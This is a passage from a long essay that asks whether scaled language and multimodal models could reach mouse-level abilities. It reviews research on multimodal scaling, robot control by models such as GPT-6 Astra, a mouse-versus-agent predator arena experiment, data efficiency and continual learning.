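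Training on images makes text prediction only slightly worse, though. If developers add 100 billion image tokens to a trillion tokens of text, s is one eleventh, e^(cs) is about 0.96 and e^(vs) is about 0.95. The model then predicts text as if it had 4% fewer parameters and had been trained on 5% less text. The penalty also shrinks with scale. With α = 0.34, making the model ten times bigger cuts the part of the penalty that comes from lost parameters by more than half.

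In this formula, the penalty shrinks as the model grows but never becomes a benefit, because c and v stay negative. The 2023 formula instead treats synergy as a constant, as *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) explains. Competition still fades as the model grows, so synergy must outweigh it at some size. The estimated size at which images start to help therefore depends partly on which formula researchers chose to fit, and neither formula justifies quoting one size for all kinds of data.

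The effects also differ between kinds of data. Sound hardly affects how well a model learns text or images, but images interfere strongly with learning sound. When Khandelwal and colleagues separated image understanding from image generation, text helped understanding but hurt generation. This is encouraging for the other-data claim, because a mouse needs to understand what it sees but doesn't need to generate images.

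Tong and colleagues found even less conflict. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. The version with raw video predicted text slightly better than the text-only model on one of two test collections, and somewhat worse on the other, which was less like the training text. Captioned images did more harm. The researchers suspect this is because captions differ in style from ordinary web pages. Their design also used separate parameters for text and images in part of each layer, so the two kinds of data had fewer shared parameters to compete for.

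Other kinds of data can help a model more than extra practice on the task itself. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion of video, captioned images or plain text. Every model trained on a mixture beat the one trained only on questions.

Adding images to the training data does not make loss fall much faster as compute grows. In the models that Shukor and colleagues trained from scratch on images and text, ten times the compute lowers the average loss by about 11%, almost exactly the rate in the formula for GPT-3. Good data may also run short. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass through the same images is worth 63% as much as new ones, a third pass 23%, and a fifth only 3%.

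### Models that predict video

Since 2025, companies have announced many systems they call world models. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) describes the aim as simulating the physical world, or at least a useful approximation of it. Such a model might take a few frames of video and a proposed action and predict what the camera will show next. This kind of prediction is closer to what a mouse needs than captioning photographs is, because an animal that can predict the results of its moves can choose between them.

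Tong and colleagues tested whether this ability comes from general video or from practice at navigation. They gave the model four frames from recordings made by robots driving around, plus a movement typed out as numbers, and had it predict the next view. A separate vision network, already trained on images and text, compressed each frame, and the model predicted the compressed version of the next frame rather than its pixels.

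The researchers gave the program a picture of the goal and had it plan a route. It tried 120 possible sequences of eight moves inside the model, compared the last predicted view in each with the goal picture, and used the closest matches to generate better sequences. The researchers scored the resulting plan by how far it strayed from the correct path.

Doubling the navigation data from 50 to 100 billion tokens improved the plans moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of other data instead improved them more, and plain video helped most. In a second experiment, with 200 billion total tokens, performance was already competitive with only 1% of the data from navigation. The model could also follow typed commands unlike anything in its navigation training, such as "get out of the shadow!", though the researchers showed this only in examples and did not score it.

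This is some of the best evidence for the claim about other kinds of data. The basic model had 2.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the number of synapses in a mouse's neocortex, and most of its skill at predicting views came from training on video unrelated to robots. A defender of scale can reasonably expect a bigger model trained on more video to do better.

But the planning test leaves out most of what makes navigation hard for a mouse. The program was given a picture of its destination, while a thirsty mouse in a new labyrinth has to explore until it finds the water. The program's four frames of memory would be little help among 63 junctions that look alike. And because it planned on recordings, it never had to deal with the consequences of its mistakes, such as a wheel slipping on the second move and making the remaining six useless.

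Predicting the next view well also doesn't guarantee that a model understands physics. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planets' orbits predicted their positions accurately but still gave a nonsensical law of gravity. A video model could make a similar error. A navigation test would probably not reveal it, because moving a camera past buildings involves almost no pushing, falling or balancing.

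## Can a language model control a body, and what does training on movement add?

A mouse spends much of its life pushing, climbing and keeping its balance, and many critics of language models think a system can't learn these things without a body. Zador and colleagues turned this objection into a standard, the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a machine passes if a person exchanging messages with it can't tell that it is a machine. The embodied version compares how well machines and animals act in the world, so skill at talking doesn't help. The task depends on the species. For example, an artificial beaver has to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel has to jump through trees.

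Zador and colleagues base their choice of animals on an argument about evolution. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who held that abstract thought works only because much older knowledge of sensing and moving supports it. Conversation hardly tests this knowledge, so a model could pass Turing's test and still lack most of a mouse's abilities. They suggest starting with worms and flies, progressing through fish and rodents to primates, and checking each virtual animal against recordings of the real one.

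Nobody seems to have given a language model the mouse's version of the test. Robot experiments come closest, and researchers ran many of them in the second half of 2026.

### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

The broadest set of experiments comes from Anthropic. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected twelve language models to bodies including a simulated humanoid, a simulated robot arm and a four-legged robot, both simulated and real. They used four kinds of connection, which differ greatly in how much work they leave to the model.

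| Connection | What the language model produces | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Motor commands, one step at a time | The best model kept the four-legged robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. Models completed 0% to 5.5% of arm tasks |
| Writing code | A program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | Several models balanced the four-legged robot for almost two seconds |
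| Training a controller | The rewards, network design and schedule for training a new network | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview did best on the legged robots, with four hours for each attempt |
| Steering | Directions for a ready-made walking controller, or corrections to a network that moves the arm | Models completed simple navigation tasks and far more of the arm tasks |

The researchers combined most of these results, excluding navigation, into one normalised score. The score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released about a year later.

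In the arm tests, the model controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. It received pictures, along with readings from force sensors in the gripper, but no coordinates for the objects. After each observation, it sent seven numbers specifying how the gripper should move. There were 40 tasks with five attempts each, and the best result was 11 successes out of 200, or 5.5%.

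The humanoid, which has 29 joints, was harder still, and no model got it to stand up from the floor even once. Slow responses can't explain this failure, because the researchers paused the simulation while a model chose its next command, and a program or a trained controller runs fast enough anyway. A model sending each command itself would be too slow in real time, since controlling a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second and the models could send only 0.2 to 0.4.

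Newer models improved most at learning from their mistakes. Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game so that no model could have read about it. Older and newer models did about equally poorly on their first attempts, but the newer ones did better on later attempts. Newer models were also better at using pictures. Older Claude models did better when another model described the scene to them in words, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly better with the picture itself.

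Spatial memory remained poor. The researchers gave models a ready-made walking controller and eleven navigation tests, such as returning to the start after all the markers along the route had vanished. The best model scored 54 out of 100. Every model also failed to steer the real robot around a loop of office corridors, often because it acted as if it had turned into a corridor when it hadn't. A compass reading helped every model they tried it on, which suggests that the models were losing track of which way they faced. By comparison, almost every mouse in the Caltech labyrinth found its way home in the dark at the first attempt.

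Language models are much better at writing code. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks that participants had completed with a robot dog less than a year earlier. It still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely, and none of the tasks required it to design the dog's low-level movements.

### Newer models move robot arms much better

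OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, beat these results within weeks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, the model receives three camera images and the positions of both arms, and replies with a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary planning software with no learned components then works out how to move the joints to get there.

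Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials. The earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time with the same software. Astra also beat all 40 networks trained on robot data on the public leaderboard, the best of which succeeded 19.3% of the time. As with CheeseBench, nobody outside the company can say how much of this improvement came from size.

Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. It lined up blocks correctly in half of its trials, which no robot-trained network did. But it built a tower in only 2% of trials, against 79% for the best robot-trained network, and in one trial it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. It never inserted tubes into a rack, while the best robot-trained network did so in 59% of trials. On tasks that test precision, Astra succeeded 4% of the time.

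Some of this weakness came from the software around the model. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) raised Astra's RoboDojo score, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, from 29.7 to 50.3 without further training. They let the model keep every picture from the trial instead of only the latest ones, and stopped each movement after about 0.8 seconds so the model could look again. They also gave it distance estimates and let it calculate positions with code. The distance estimates alone reduced the times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 in a sample of 42 trials. Anthropic's July results may therefore also understate what those models could do with better software.

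Other language models share Astra's pattern of strengths. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The four models scored 0.86 to 0.99 out of 1 for following instructions such as picking up a block of a certain colour. For skills such as pouring, scooping and using both arms, they scored 0.39 to 0.47, while the four robot-trained networks in the comparison scored 0.63 to 0.66. All four language models scored zero for stacking bowls, mostly because they kept failing to grasp the rim.

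*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026) reports the highest scores. Before each test, Astra studied recordings of successful attempts and wrote itself notes and small programs. The team also allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under these conditions, it succeeded in 81.9% of RoboDojo trials and more than 95% on several sets of LIBERO tasks. Anthropic's kitchen tasks also came from the LIBERO family, but the versions and the amount of help differed.

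On real robots, Astra had no recordings to study and usually no more than an hour. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one robot. Retrying is also harder on a real machine because motors overheat, safety stops end the trial, and the robot may be unable to recover a dropped object. Zhang and colleagues halted their own real-robot tests because Astra kept making unsafe movements and damaged equipment.

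### What a network learns from recorded movement

The robot-trained networks in these comparisons are mostly vision-language-action models. They take camera pictures, a written instruction and usually the positions of the robot's joints as input, and their output is movement. Developers typically build one like this:

1. They start with a multimodal model that has already learned from text and images.
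2. People steer robots by remote control through tasks such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the pictures and movements.
3. The developers train the model to produce the recorded movement when it gets the matching picture and instruction.
4. In use, the network plans a short run of movements, carries out some or all of them, and looks again. π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, plans 50 steps at a time.

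Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) outputs movements as tokens, much as a chatbot outputs words. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, adds a separate part that starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a smooth movement.

Pretraining on text and images helps a network control a robot mainly when the task involves things missing from its robot recordings. If those recordings only show cups being picked up, the network may still recognize a toy dinosaur. Google DeepMind reported that RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, surroundings or instructions, while its predecessor, trained only on robot data, succeeded in 32%.

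*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what training on recorded movement adds. It compares Astra alone, π0.5 alone, and the two together, with Astra accepting or changing the movements that π0.5 proposed.

| Simulated tasks | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks with robot hands (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |
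| Simple household tasks that π0.5 had trained on | 28% | 52% | 52% |
| Longer household tasks that π0.5 had trained on | 16% | 12% | 28% |
| Longer household tasks that were new to π0.5 | 56% | 4% | 36% |
| Ten tasks with one arm, with no training data available | 98% | 36% | 92% |

Training on movement made a large difference for robot hands, where π0.5 had trained on 1,000 recordings. When Astra and π0.5 worked together on these tasks, Astra changed only 12% of the steps, often to recover from a missed grasp. But π0.5 was nearly useless on longer tasks it hadn't trained on, and its suggestions made Astra worse at them. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) found the same on five other sets of tasks, where neither system had special training and Astra completed every task that π0.5 did, and more.

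Berman and colleagues also let language models correct MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. On familiar tasks, every language model made MolmoAct worse because it overruled good suggestions. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never do, Mythos Preview completed a significant share. So recorded practice gives a network physical skill, but only in situations similar to the practice. A language model copes better with unfamiliar requests but is clumsy.

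### Turning an object in the hand

Mice turn seeds in their forepaws while they eat. In the closest robot test, the task was to rotate an object steadily in a simulated robot hand. The Galbot Team compared Astra with small networks trained on each task by reinforcement learning. With a cylinder, the small network stayed on target 76.9% of the time and Astra 0.5%. With a rectangular block, the figures were 63.5% and 4.4%.

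Astra never dropped the block, but turned it much too slowly. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and find a new place while the others hold on, and Astra mostly just held on. The trained networks had some advantages, since they received different sensor readings and could change their commands more often.

There was a similar gap in walking. The Galbot Team asked Astra to plan a simulated humanoid's movements along an obstacle course, and a trained controller tried to carry them out. Each half-second of movement required 1,625 numbers that had to be consistent with each other, including the speed and position of 29 joints. The simulation paused while Astra planned, so it had all the time it needed. With Astra planning, the humanoid fell on the first attempt and barely moved on the next three. On the fifth, it stayed upright for 30 seconds and walked 3.8 metres, but was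 still 6.5 metres from the goal. PASSAGE, a system trained to plan such movements, got the humanoid to the goal in 13 seconds.

This test used a single course, and writing out over a thousand numbers may be an unusually bad way to make a language model control walking. Still, a newborn mouse can't walk either, and it doesn't learn to by reading. PASSAGE and the hand controllers suggest that a network much smaller than Astra can learn these movements with the right practice.

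### Does more robot data bring steady improvement?

If recorded practice supplies the missing skill, developers could record much more of it. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) states that the amount and variety of robot data limit how well vision-language-action models cope with new situations. Developers can download text, but most robot recordings require a person to operate the robot throughout.

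The start-up Generalist AI has reported the largest test of whether robot performance follows a scaling law. In November 2025 it announced GEN-0, a family of models trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, or about fifteen two-year mouse lifetimes, including sleep. As the company increased the training data, the models' error in predicting the next movement on later tasks fell along a power law, the same kind of curve that Kaplan and colleagues found for text. Models with a billion parameters stopped learning from new data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving.

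*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured success on real robots instead, using more than 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials. Performance in new places and with new objects improved roughly as a power law with the number of different places and objects in the training data. Adding demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. After training on data that four people collected in one afternoon, the robots succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in unfamiliar places.

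These results support the other-data claim, but not the text-only claim, because the networks are largely transformers and the gains come from giving them more experience of movement. As with scaling laws for text, we can't use a lower error in predicting the next movement to tell when a robot will be able to insert a plug. Hours are also a poor measure of training data if a robot learns less from a thousand hours in one kitchen than from ten hours in each of a hundred kitchens.

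Robots can also practise in simulation, without a human operator. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a small language model whenever a robot program it wrote worked in a physics simulation. Its success at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44%, and it reached 76% on a real arm. The model's size stayed at 7 billion parameters, so the improvement came entirely from practice.

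### A simulated rat

The best evidence about rodent movement comes from a project with no language model in it. Diego Aldarondo and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, built a rat's body in a physics simulator, with realistic bones and joints. They filmed real rats moving freely and tracked each animal's body in three dimensions. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make the simulated rat copy the real ones. At each moment, the network received the state of the simulated body and the movement the real rat was about to make. It output the forces for the joints, and it got more reward the more closely the body followed the real rat.

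The network learned to reproduce a wide range of rat behaviour, including movements not in its training data. The researchers had also recorded activity in the real rats' motor cortex and in a part of the striatum that helps control movement. Activity in the network predicted activity in both regions better than any measurement of the rats' movements did. This suggests that those regions compute how to produce an intended movement, as the network does.

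So a network can learn how a rat moves from recordings of rats and practice in a simulated body, without any text. That removes one possible reason for thinking machines can't reach mouse-level movement. It also suggests that this part of the problem doesn't require language, though language may still be a useful source of other knowledge.

But the simulated rat only copied movements a real rat had already chosen, such as rearing up or grooming itself. The network had to find the forces that would reproduce them. It didn't look for food or decide whether a noise was dangerous. The project therefore covers much of how a rodent moves, but almost none of how it decides what to do.

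### Does the body have to be real?

Zador and colleagues accept a simulated animal, but expect that moving a successful one into a real robot will take more work. The cube-stacking model transferred well from simulation to a real robot. For forecasting what AI will be able to do, a simulated body is probably good enough for learning basic control, because developers can check the result on a real machine later.

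A simulation leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of or couldn't model. The Joint Research Team points out that simulations have predicted real results for short tabletop tasks, but that nobody has shown this for long household tasks. A mouse's world is full of things that are hard to simulate, such as loose soil, bending grass and drifting smells, so a simulated mouse that does well on a smooth floor may do badly in a hedge.

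Most robot simulations also pause while the model computes, an advantage no animal has. On RoboDojo, the Joint Research Team's version of Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing for tasks whose standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement. In a simulated apartment where time kept running, Astra monitored an egg as it cooked and correctly chose to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the egg was charred by the time it had done so.

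### Is slowness the main problem?

If speed were the only problem, better chips would solve it. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that the old objections about slow responses and poor spatial understanding are starting to weaken. He suspects that the remaining delays are surmountable, though he accepts that language models still control robots far less well than dedicated systems do. But in the walking test, each call to Astra took about 40 seconds, so 30 seconds of walking took 2.8 hours. Astra would have to become more than 300 times faster to control the walk in real time.

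One way around this is for a slow planning process to produce a movement at first and then hand it over to a fast, reflexive system, a design principle that Zador and colleagues take from animals. Language models can already do something similar by writing programs. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, Astra played a simulated piano by writing a controller that sent 45 joint commands to two robot hands every twentieth of a second. Combining Astra with π0.5 also divides the work between a slow system and a fast one, though Astra still has to review the proposed movements.

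We can estimate how much a model's slowness matters by comparing tests that pause while it thinks with tests that don't. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports two such comparisons. In one, AI systems finished about the same share of tasks either way, but when the world kept moving, collisions rose twelvefold and the share of runs that finished without any safety problem fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. In the other, which used 54 tasks involving moving objects or changing scenes, Astra solved 17 when the world kept moving and 23 when it paused. The other 31 remained unsolved even with unlimited time to think.

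*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), which tests AI agents in environments that run in real time, gives more weight to speed and concludes that slow responses are the primary reason for failure. Pausing the environment raised the success rate of GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, from 6.0% to 29.8%. Slowness makes these models unsafe around anything that moves, and a mouse that slow could not escape predators. But Luna still failed about 70% of the tasks with the environment paused, so a faster version of the same model would still be clumsy.

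Lack of practice explains more of the clumsiness. The networks that could turn a cylinder, walk an obstacle course or copy a rat had all practised that kind of movement, and building them didn't require a new theory of intelligence. A defender of language models would naturally conclude that a single network could learn from text, pictures and movement together. That is plausible, but the best results so far come from joining two separate systems, and nobody has shown one network with both Astra's understanding and a trained controller's skill.

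Some failures don't seem to come from a lack of speed or skill. In the simulated apartment, Astra opened the refrigerator to put away milk, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It could open the door, and had presumably learned that refrigerators should stay shut. In another run, it had to turn off an unfamiliar tap, and it kept pushing the handle instead of turning it while the sink overflowed. It had plenty of feedback that this wasn't working, but it kept adjusting the same movement instead of trying a different one. The Joint Research Team describes only a few such runs, so we can't tell how common the problem is.

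## Why do mice learn from so few trials, and can scale make up for it?

A mouse can change its behaviour after a single bad experience. *Of Mice and Machines* makes the most direct comparison with AI on this point. Shuo Han and colleagues had mice and simulated agents cross an arena containing a robot predator.

Eight thirsty mice had to cross a six-sided arena nearly three metres wide to get water. Obstacles hid parts of the arena, and a robot started each trial out of the mouse's sight. Whenever the robot could see the mouse, it drove towards the mouse. Otherwise it went to look at a random hidden spot. A mouse that came within 27.5 centimetres of the robot got a puff of air.

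The researchers then trained agents by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the arena. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for a puff. The main agent used TD-MPC2, a method in which the agent learns to predict the results of its actions and plans a few steps ahead, each a quarter of a second long.

| | Mice | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings without capture | 86% | about 80% |
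| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Paths mostly along a wall | about 70% | 0% |
| Crossings with a wait near the start | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average length of a crossing | 14.0 steps | 7.1 steps |

The agents succeeded almost as often as the mice but took far more risks. Mice stopped at the entrance and behind obstacles when they couldn't see the robot, while the agents ran straight for the goal. Mice also began avoiding the robot after one puff, whereas agents typically needed several. Fully training an agent took 100,000 steps, equivalent to about seven hours of simulated running, or roughly 14,000 crossings at a trained agent's pace.

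More training didn't make the agents careful. Han and colleagues trained agents with two other reinforcement learning methods, and those also became reckless with enough practice. This is probably partly because the penalty for a puff was no larger than the reward for reaching the goal. The researchers reasoned that a drink and a puff are both mild for a mouse. But mice descend from animals that avoided real predators, and they react to the puff as if much more were at stake.

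### Teaching an agent to be afraid

Han and colleagues then made two changes to the way the agent learns. Like many reinforcement learning programs, the agent uses replay, which means it stores past experiences and trains on samples of them. For the first change, they multiplied the penalty in each bad experience by 200. In short tests they also varied the share of bad experiences in each sample, and one half worked best. Amplifying the penalties made the agent's paths more varied and brought it closer to the walls, but it still didn't wait at the entrance.

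The second change makes the agent avoid situations where a wrong move would be costly. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward for taking action a in situation s. After each step, it adjusts this estimate towards a target, which the researchers changed to

target = r + γ × [Q(s′, π(s′)) − α × Var(Q(s′, a))]

r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is its new situation, and π(s′) is the action it would choose there. The factor γ, set to 0.995, makes later rewards count slightly less. Var is the variance of the estimated values across a sample of 400 possible actions, and α sets the size of the penalty. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary rule.

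The variance is small when all actions lead to similar results. It rises sharply when the robot appears, because some moves lead to safety and others to capture. Suppose that every action in a sheltered spot has an estimated value of 0.6, while in the open half the actions are worth 0.65 and half are worth −0.75. An ordinary agent prefers the open, because it expects to choose one of the good actions. But the variance there is 0.49, so an agent with α = 0.2 lowers the value of being in the open from 0.65 to about 0.55 and prefers shelter.

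With both changes, the agent waited in 32.4% of its crossings and took 13.9 steps on average, both close to the figures for mice. The overlap between the places it visited and those mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because it measures only whether agents and mice went to the same places, not how often or in what way. The modified agent still used the middle of the arena more than mice did. Training was unstable, and caution emerged only with certain settings. The comparison also pooled data from two modified agents with different penalties, which may have widened the coverage. The experiment does show that a small change to the learning rule can produce caution that more practice did not, but it doesn't show an agent learning from one puff.

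Recordings of the mice helped too. One algorithm that learned from them reproduced the mice's waiting, but copying their actions alone did not solve the task.

Han and colleagues also had a version of GPT-4 steer the simulated mouse. At each step, the model received a picture of the arena and a description of the task, and replied with one move and a line about its strategy. It wrote that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal" but entered the arena as recklessly as the standard agents. It did dodge the robot once the robot was in view.

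This is weak evidence about language models. The researchers ran few trials because of the cost, and much stronger models have come out since. They prompted the model for a small move every time and never mentioned waiting. The prompt also included a sample reply about avoiding places where the predator might be, so the model may have imitated the sample's cautious tone.

### What a mouse inherits

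The simplest explanation for learning from one puff is that the mouse had little left to learn. Han and colleagues attribute its quick reaction to millions of years of evolution. They also note that mice keep following the walls even when they know the task well, probably because the habit is inborn.

Anthony Zador, who co-wrote the proposal for an embodied Turing test, argued in 2019 that much of what animals do well comes from inherited circuits rather than clever learning. But a genome is far too small to list those circuits connection by connection. A mouse's genome has about 2.7 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so at two bits per letter it holds about 5.4 billion bits. Identifying one neuron among 70 million takes about 26 bits, so listing the target of each of half a trillion synapses would take about 13 trillion bits, more than 2,000 times what the genome can hold.

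Zador concluded that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a full wiring diagram. This limits what inheritance can explain. A mouse can inherit a wariness of anything that rushes at it, but it has to learn where the water is in a laboratory.

Inheritance can also speed up learning by determining what an animal cares about. If Steven Byrnes is right that a hardwired steering subsystem sets the brain's rewards, fear affects a mouse's learning in roughly the way that multiplying the penalties by 200 affected the agent's.

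Curiosity seems to be another such drive. The Transmitter's *Wouldn't you like to know?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mice chose between odours that revealed whether a reward was coming and odours that gave no clue. They usually chose the informative ones, and gave up some reward to get the information. Part of the frontal cortex represented the value of information differently from the value of a reward. Such a drive would explain why thirsty mice in the Caltech labyrinth kept exploring after they found the water.

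### Could a larger model need less data?

We can't directly compare how much data mice and language models learn from, because mice don't learn from text, but we can make a rough comparison with people. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood. The best models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many.

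The standard scaling formula lets us estimate how much of this gap a bigger model could close. Chinchilla reached its loss of 1.974 with 1.4 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times as many as Patel's adult. If the model were infinitely large, the term for its size would vanish, and it would reach the same loss when

2085/D^0.3658 = 1.974 − 1.817

which gives D ≈ 190 billion tokens. So even unlimited size would reduce the text needed by a factor of only about seven. This calculation goes far beyond the models behind the formula and assumes the usual way of training, but the shortfall is so large that moderate errors wouldn't matter.

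Loss isn't a fair measure of what people learn, though. People learn more from text than language models do, yet even small models like GPT-2 seem to predict the next token better than people, as Gwern Branwen (2024) points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*.

Some people try to close the gap by counting everything that reaches the eyes, ears and skin, which would also give a mouse a great deal of data. Branwen objects that most of this input is repetitive, and that blind and deaf people often have normal reasoning ability. He also doubts that curiosity explains the gap, because children don't choose especially informative things to learn from and may watch the same video hundreds of times.

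Branwen suspects that brains learn from little data because they are so large relative to it. A mouse has nearly 8,000 synapses for every second of a two-year life, while Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens of text. He proposes training models with trillions of parameters on a small, varied collection of data, making relatively few but large adjustments to the parameters. He rates the idea as "unlikely". If it worked, scale would reduce the need for data, but only with this different way of training.

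### Does pretraining play the part of evolution?

A better reply from defenders of scaling is that a model's training corresponds to much more than one lifetime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument to Patel in February 2026, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. A brain starts life with a lot of structure, whereas a language model starts with random parameters. Amodei therefore places pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, somewhere between evolution and human learning. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He accepts that the difference in data is a puzzle, but guesses that it doesn't matter.

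If pretraining is analogous to evolution, a model inherits far more information than a mouse. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, some 500 times the capacity of a mouse's genome. That leaves plenty of room for whatever evolution encoded in the genome. But training on text may not put it there, because pretraining favours accurate predictions of text, whereas evolution favoured mice that stayed alive.

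There is some evidence that trained networks learn quickly. Branwen cites several like-for-like comparisons in which networks seem to learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do. In one, researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with a transformer's. In another, language models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. The best models also did well on average on CheeseBench without any change to their parameters.

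Patel is not convinced, and in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he asked why companies pay for special environments to train models to use a web browser or Excel if those models are close to learning like people. Comparing pretraining to evolution doesn't explain the need for this extra training, which comes after pretraining. Amodei answered in the interview that companies aren't trying to teach every skill separately. He expects broad practice to generalise, as it did when OpenAI moved from training GPT-1 on a narrow collection of text to training GPT-2 on a wide range of web pages.

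That may well happen for office software. But to learn a mouse's skills, a model would have to practice things like avoiding predators, and neither more text nor training in Excel provides that practice.

### What happens when the prompt fills up?

In-context learning lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most language models remember nothing from one conversation to the next. Patel reports that when he writes essays with a model, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs and then improve in response to his rewrites, but by the end of the session it has lost what it learned about his style. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that this is a matter of Patel's skill with the tools.

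Saved notes can preserve a writing style, but what a mouse sees takes up much more space. Amodei points out that a million tokens of text can hold days of human learning. But if a model takes in one picture a second at 256 tokens each, a million tokens last only 65 minutes. The seven-hour night in the Caltech labyrinth would need about 6.5 million tokens, and a two-year life about 16 billion. A model could save space by keeping only summaries, but it might lose a detail that matters later.

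Amodei considers longer prompts an engineering problem and sees nothing to prevent them. When Patel said that people report models getting worse as prompts get very long, Amodei suggested that this happens when developers train a model on shorter prompts than it later has to handle.

Byrnes thinks no prompt will be long enough. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He imagines training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts the model couldn't build on them, because each concept depends on earlier ones and the model would have to make sense of them all with parameters that never change. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth.

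A commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write good ones. Byrnes answered that such notes only add more textbook material, which the model must still read with the same unchanged parameters. Nobody has run an experiment to test who is right.

Byrnes's objection matters less for mice than for mathematicians. Remembering where the water is requires keeping track of information, which a language model might do with a long enough prompt or a good set of notes. The objection applies better to development, as a pup becomes an adult that can climb, forage and raise young, and each skill builds on earlier ones.

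### Storing new knowledge in the parameters

Developers could instead let a model's parameters keep changing while people use it. They don't, partly because every safety review and test applies to a particular set of parameters. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification is a bigger drawback than the computing time the updates would take.

The other problem is that new learning tends to overwrite old learning. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by training Qwen3, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. Answering the test questions took more than repeating the facts. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it.

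When the training repeated each fact in nearly the same words, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning the twentieth. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it could answer 46%. In a separate experiment, whether the model retained an old fact depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the old one.

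The forgotten facts often left a trace. For facts that the model could no longer use at all, it still gave the original statement a higher probability than before training, and most of its wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. This suggests that the model had partly lost access to the facts rather than the facts themselves, though the researchers didn't show that anyone could recover them.

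Even the better method damaged the model's other abilities. After the model learned twenty facts, its score on 100 unrelated questions and exercises fell from 81% to 62%. A mouse could not survive for long if it lost that much ability every time it learned twenty new feeding places.

Before any of this training, Qwen3 correctly answered 83% of questions that required using a new invented fact from its prompt, compared with about 46% on the same kinds of question about facts stored in its parameters. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of facts were different, but it supports Amodei's confidence in in-context learning. It also shows how much accuracy a model could lose when a fact is no longer in its prompt.

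Bigger models may not forget less. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as language models grew. *CLaaS* tries to limit forgetting with replay, which means training the model again on earlier experiences from its use.

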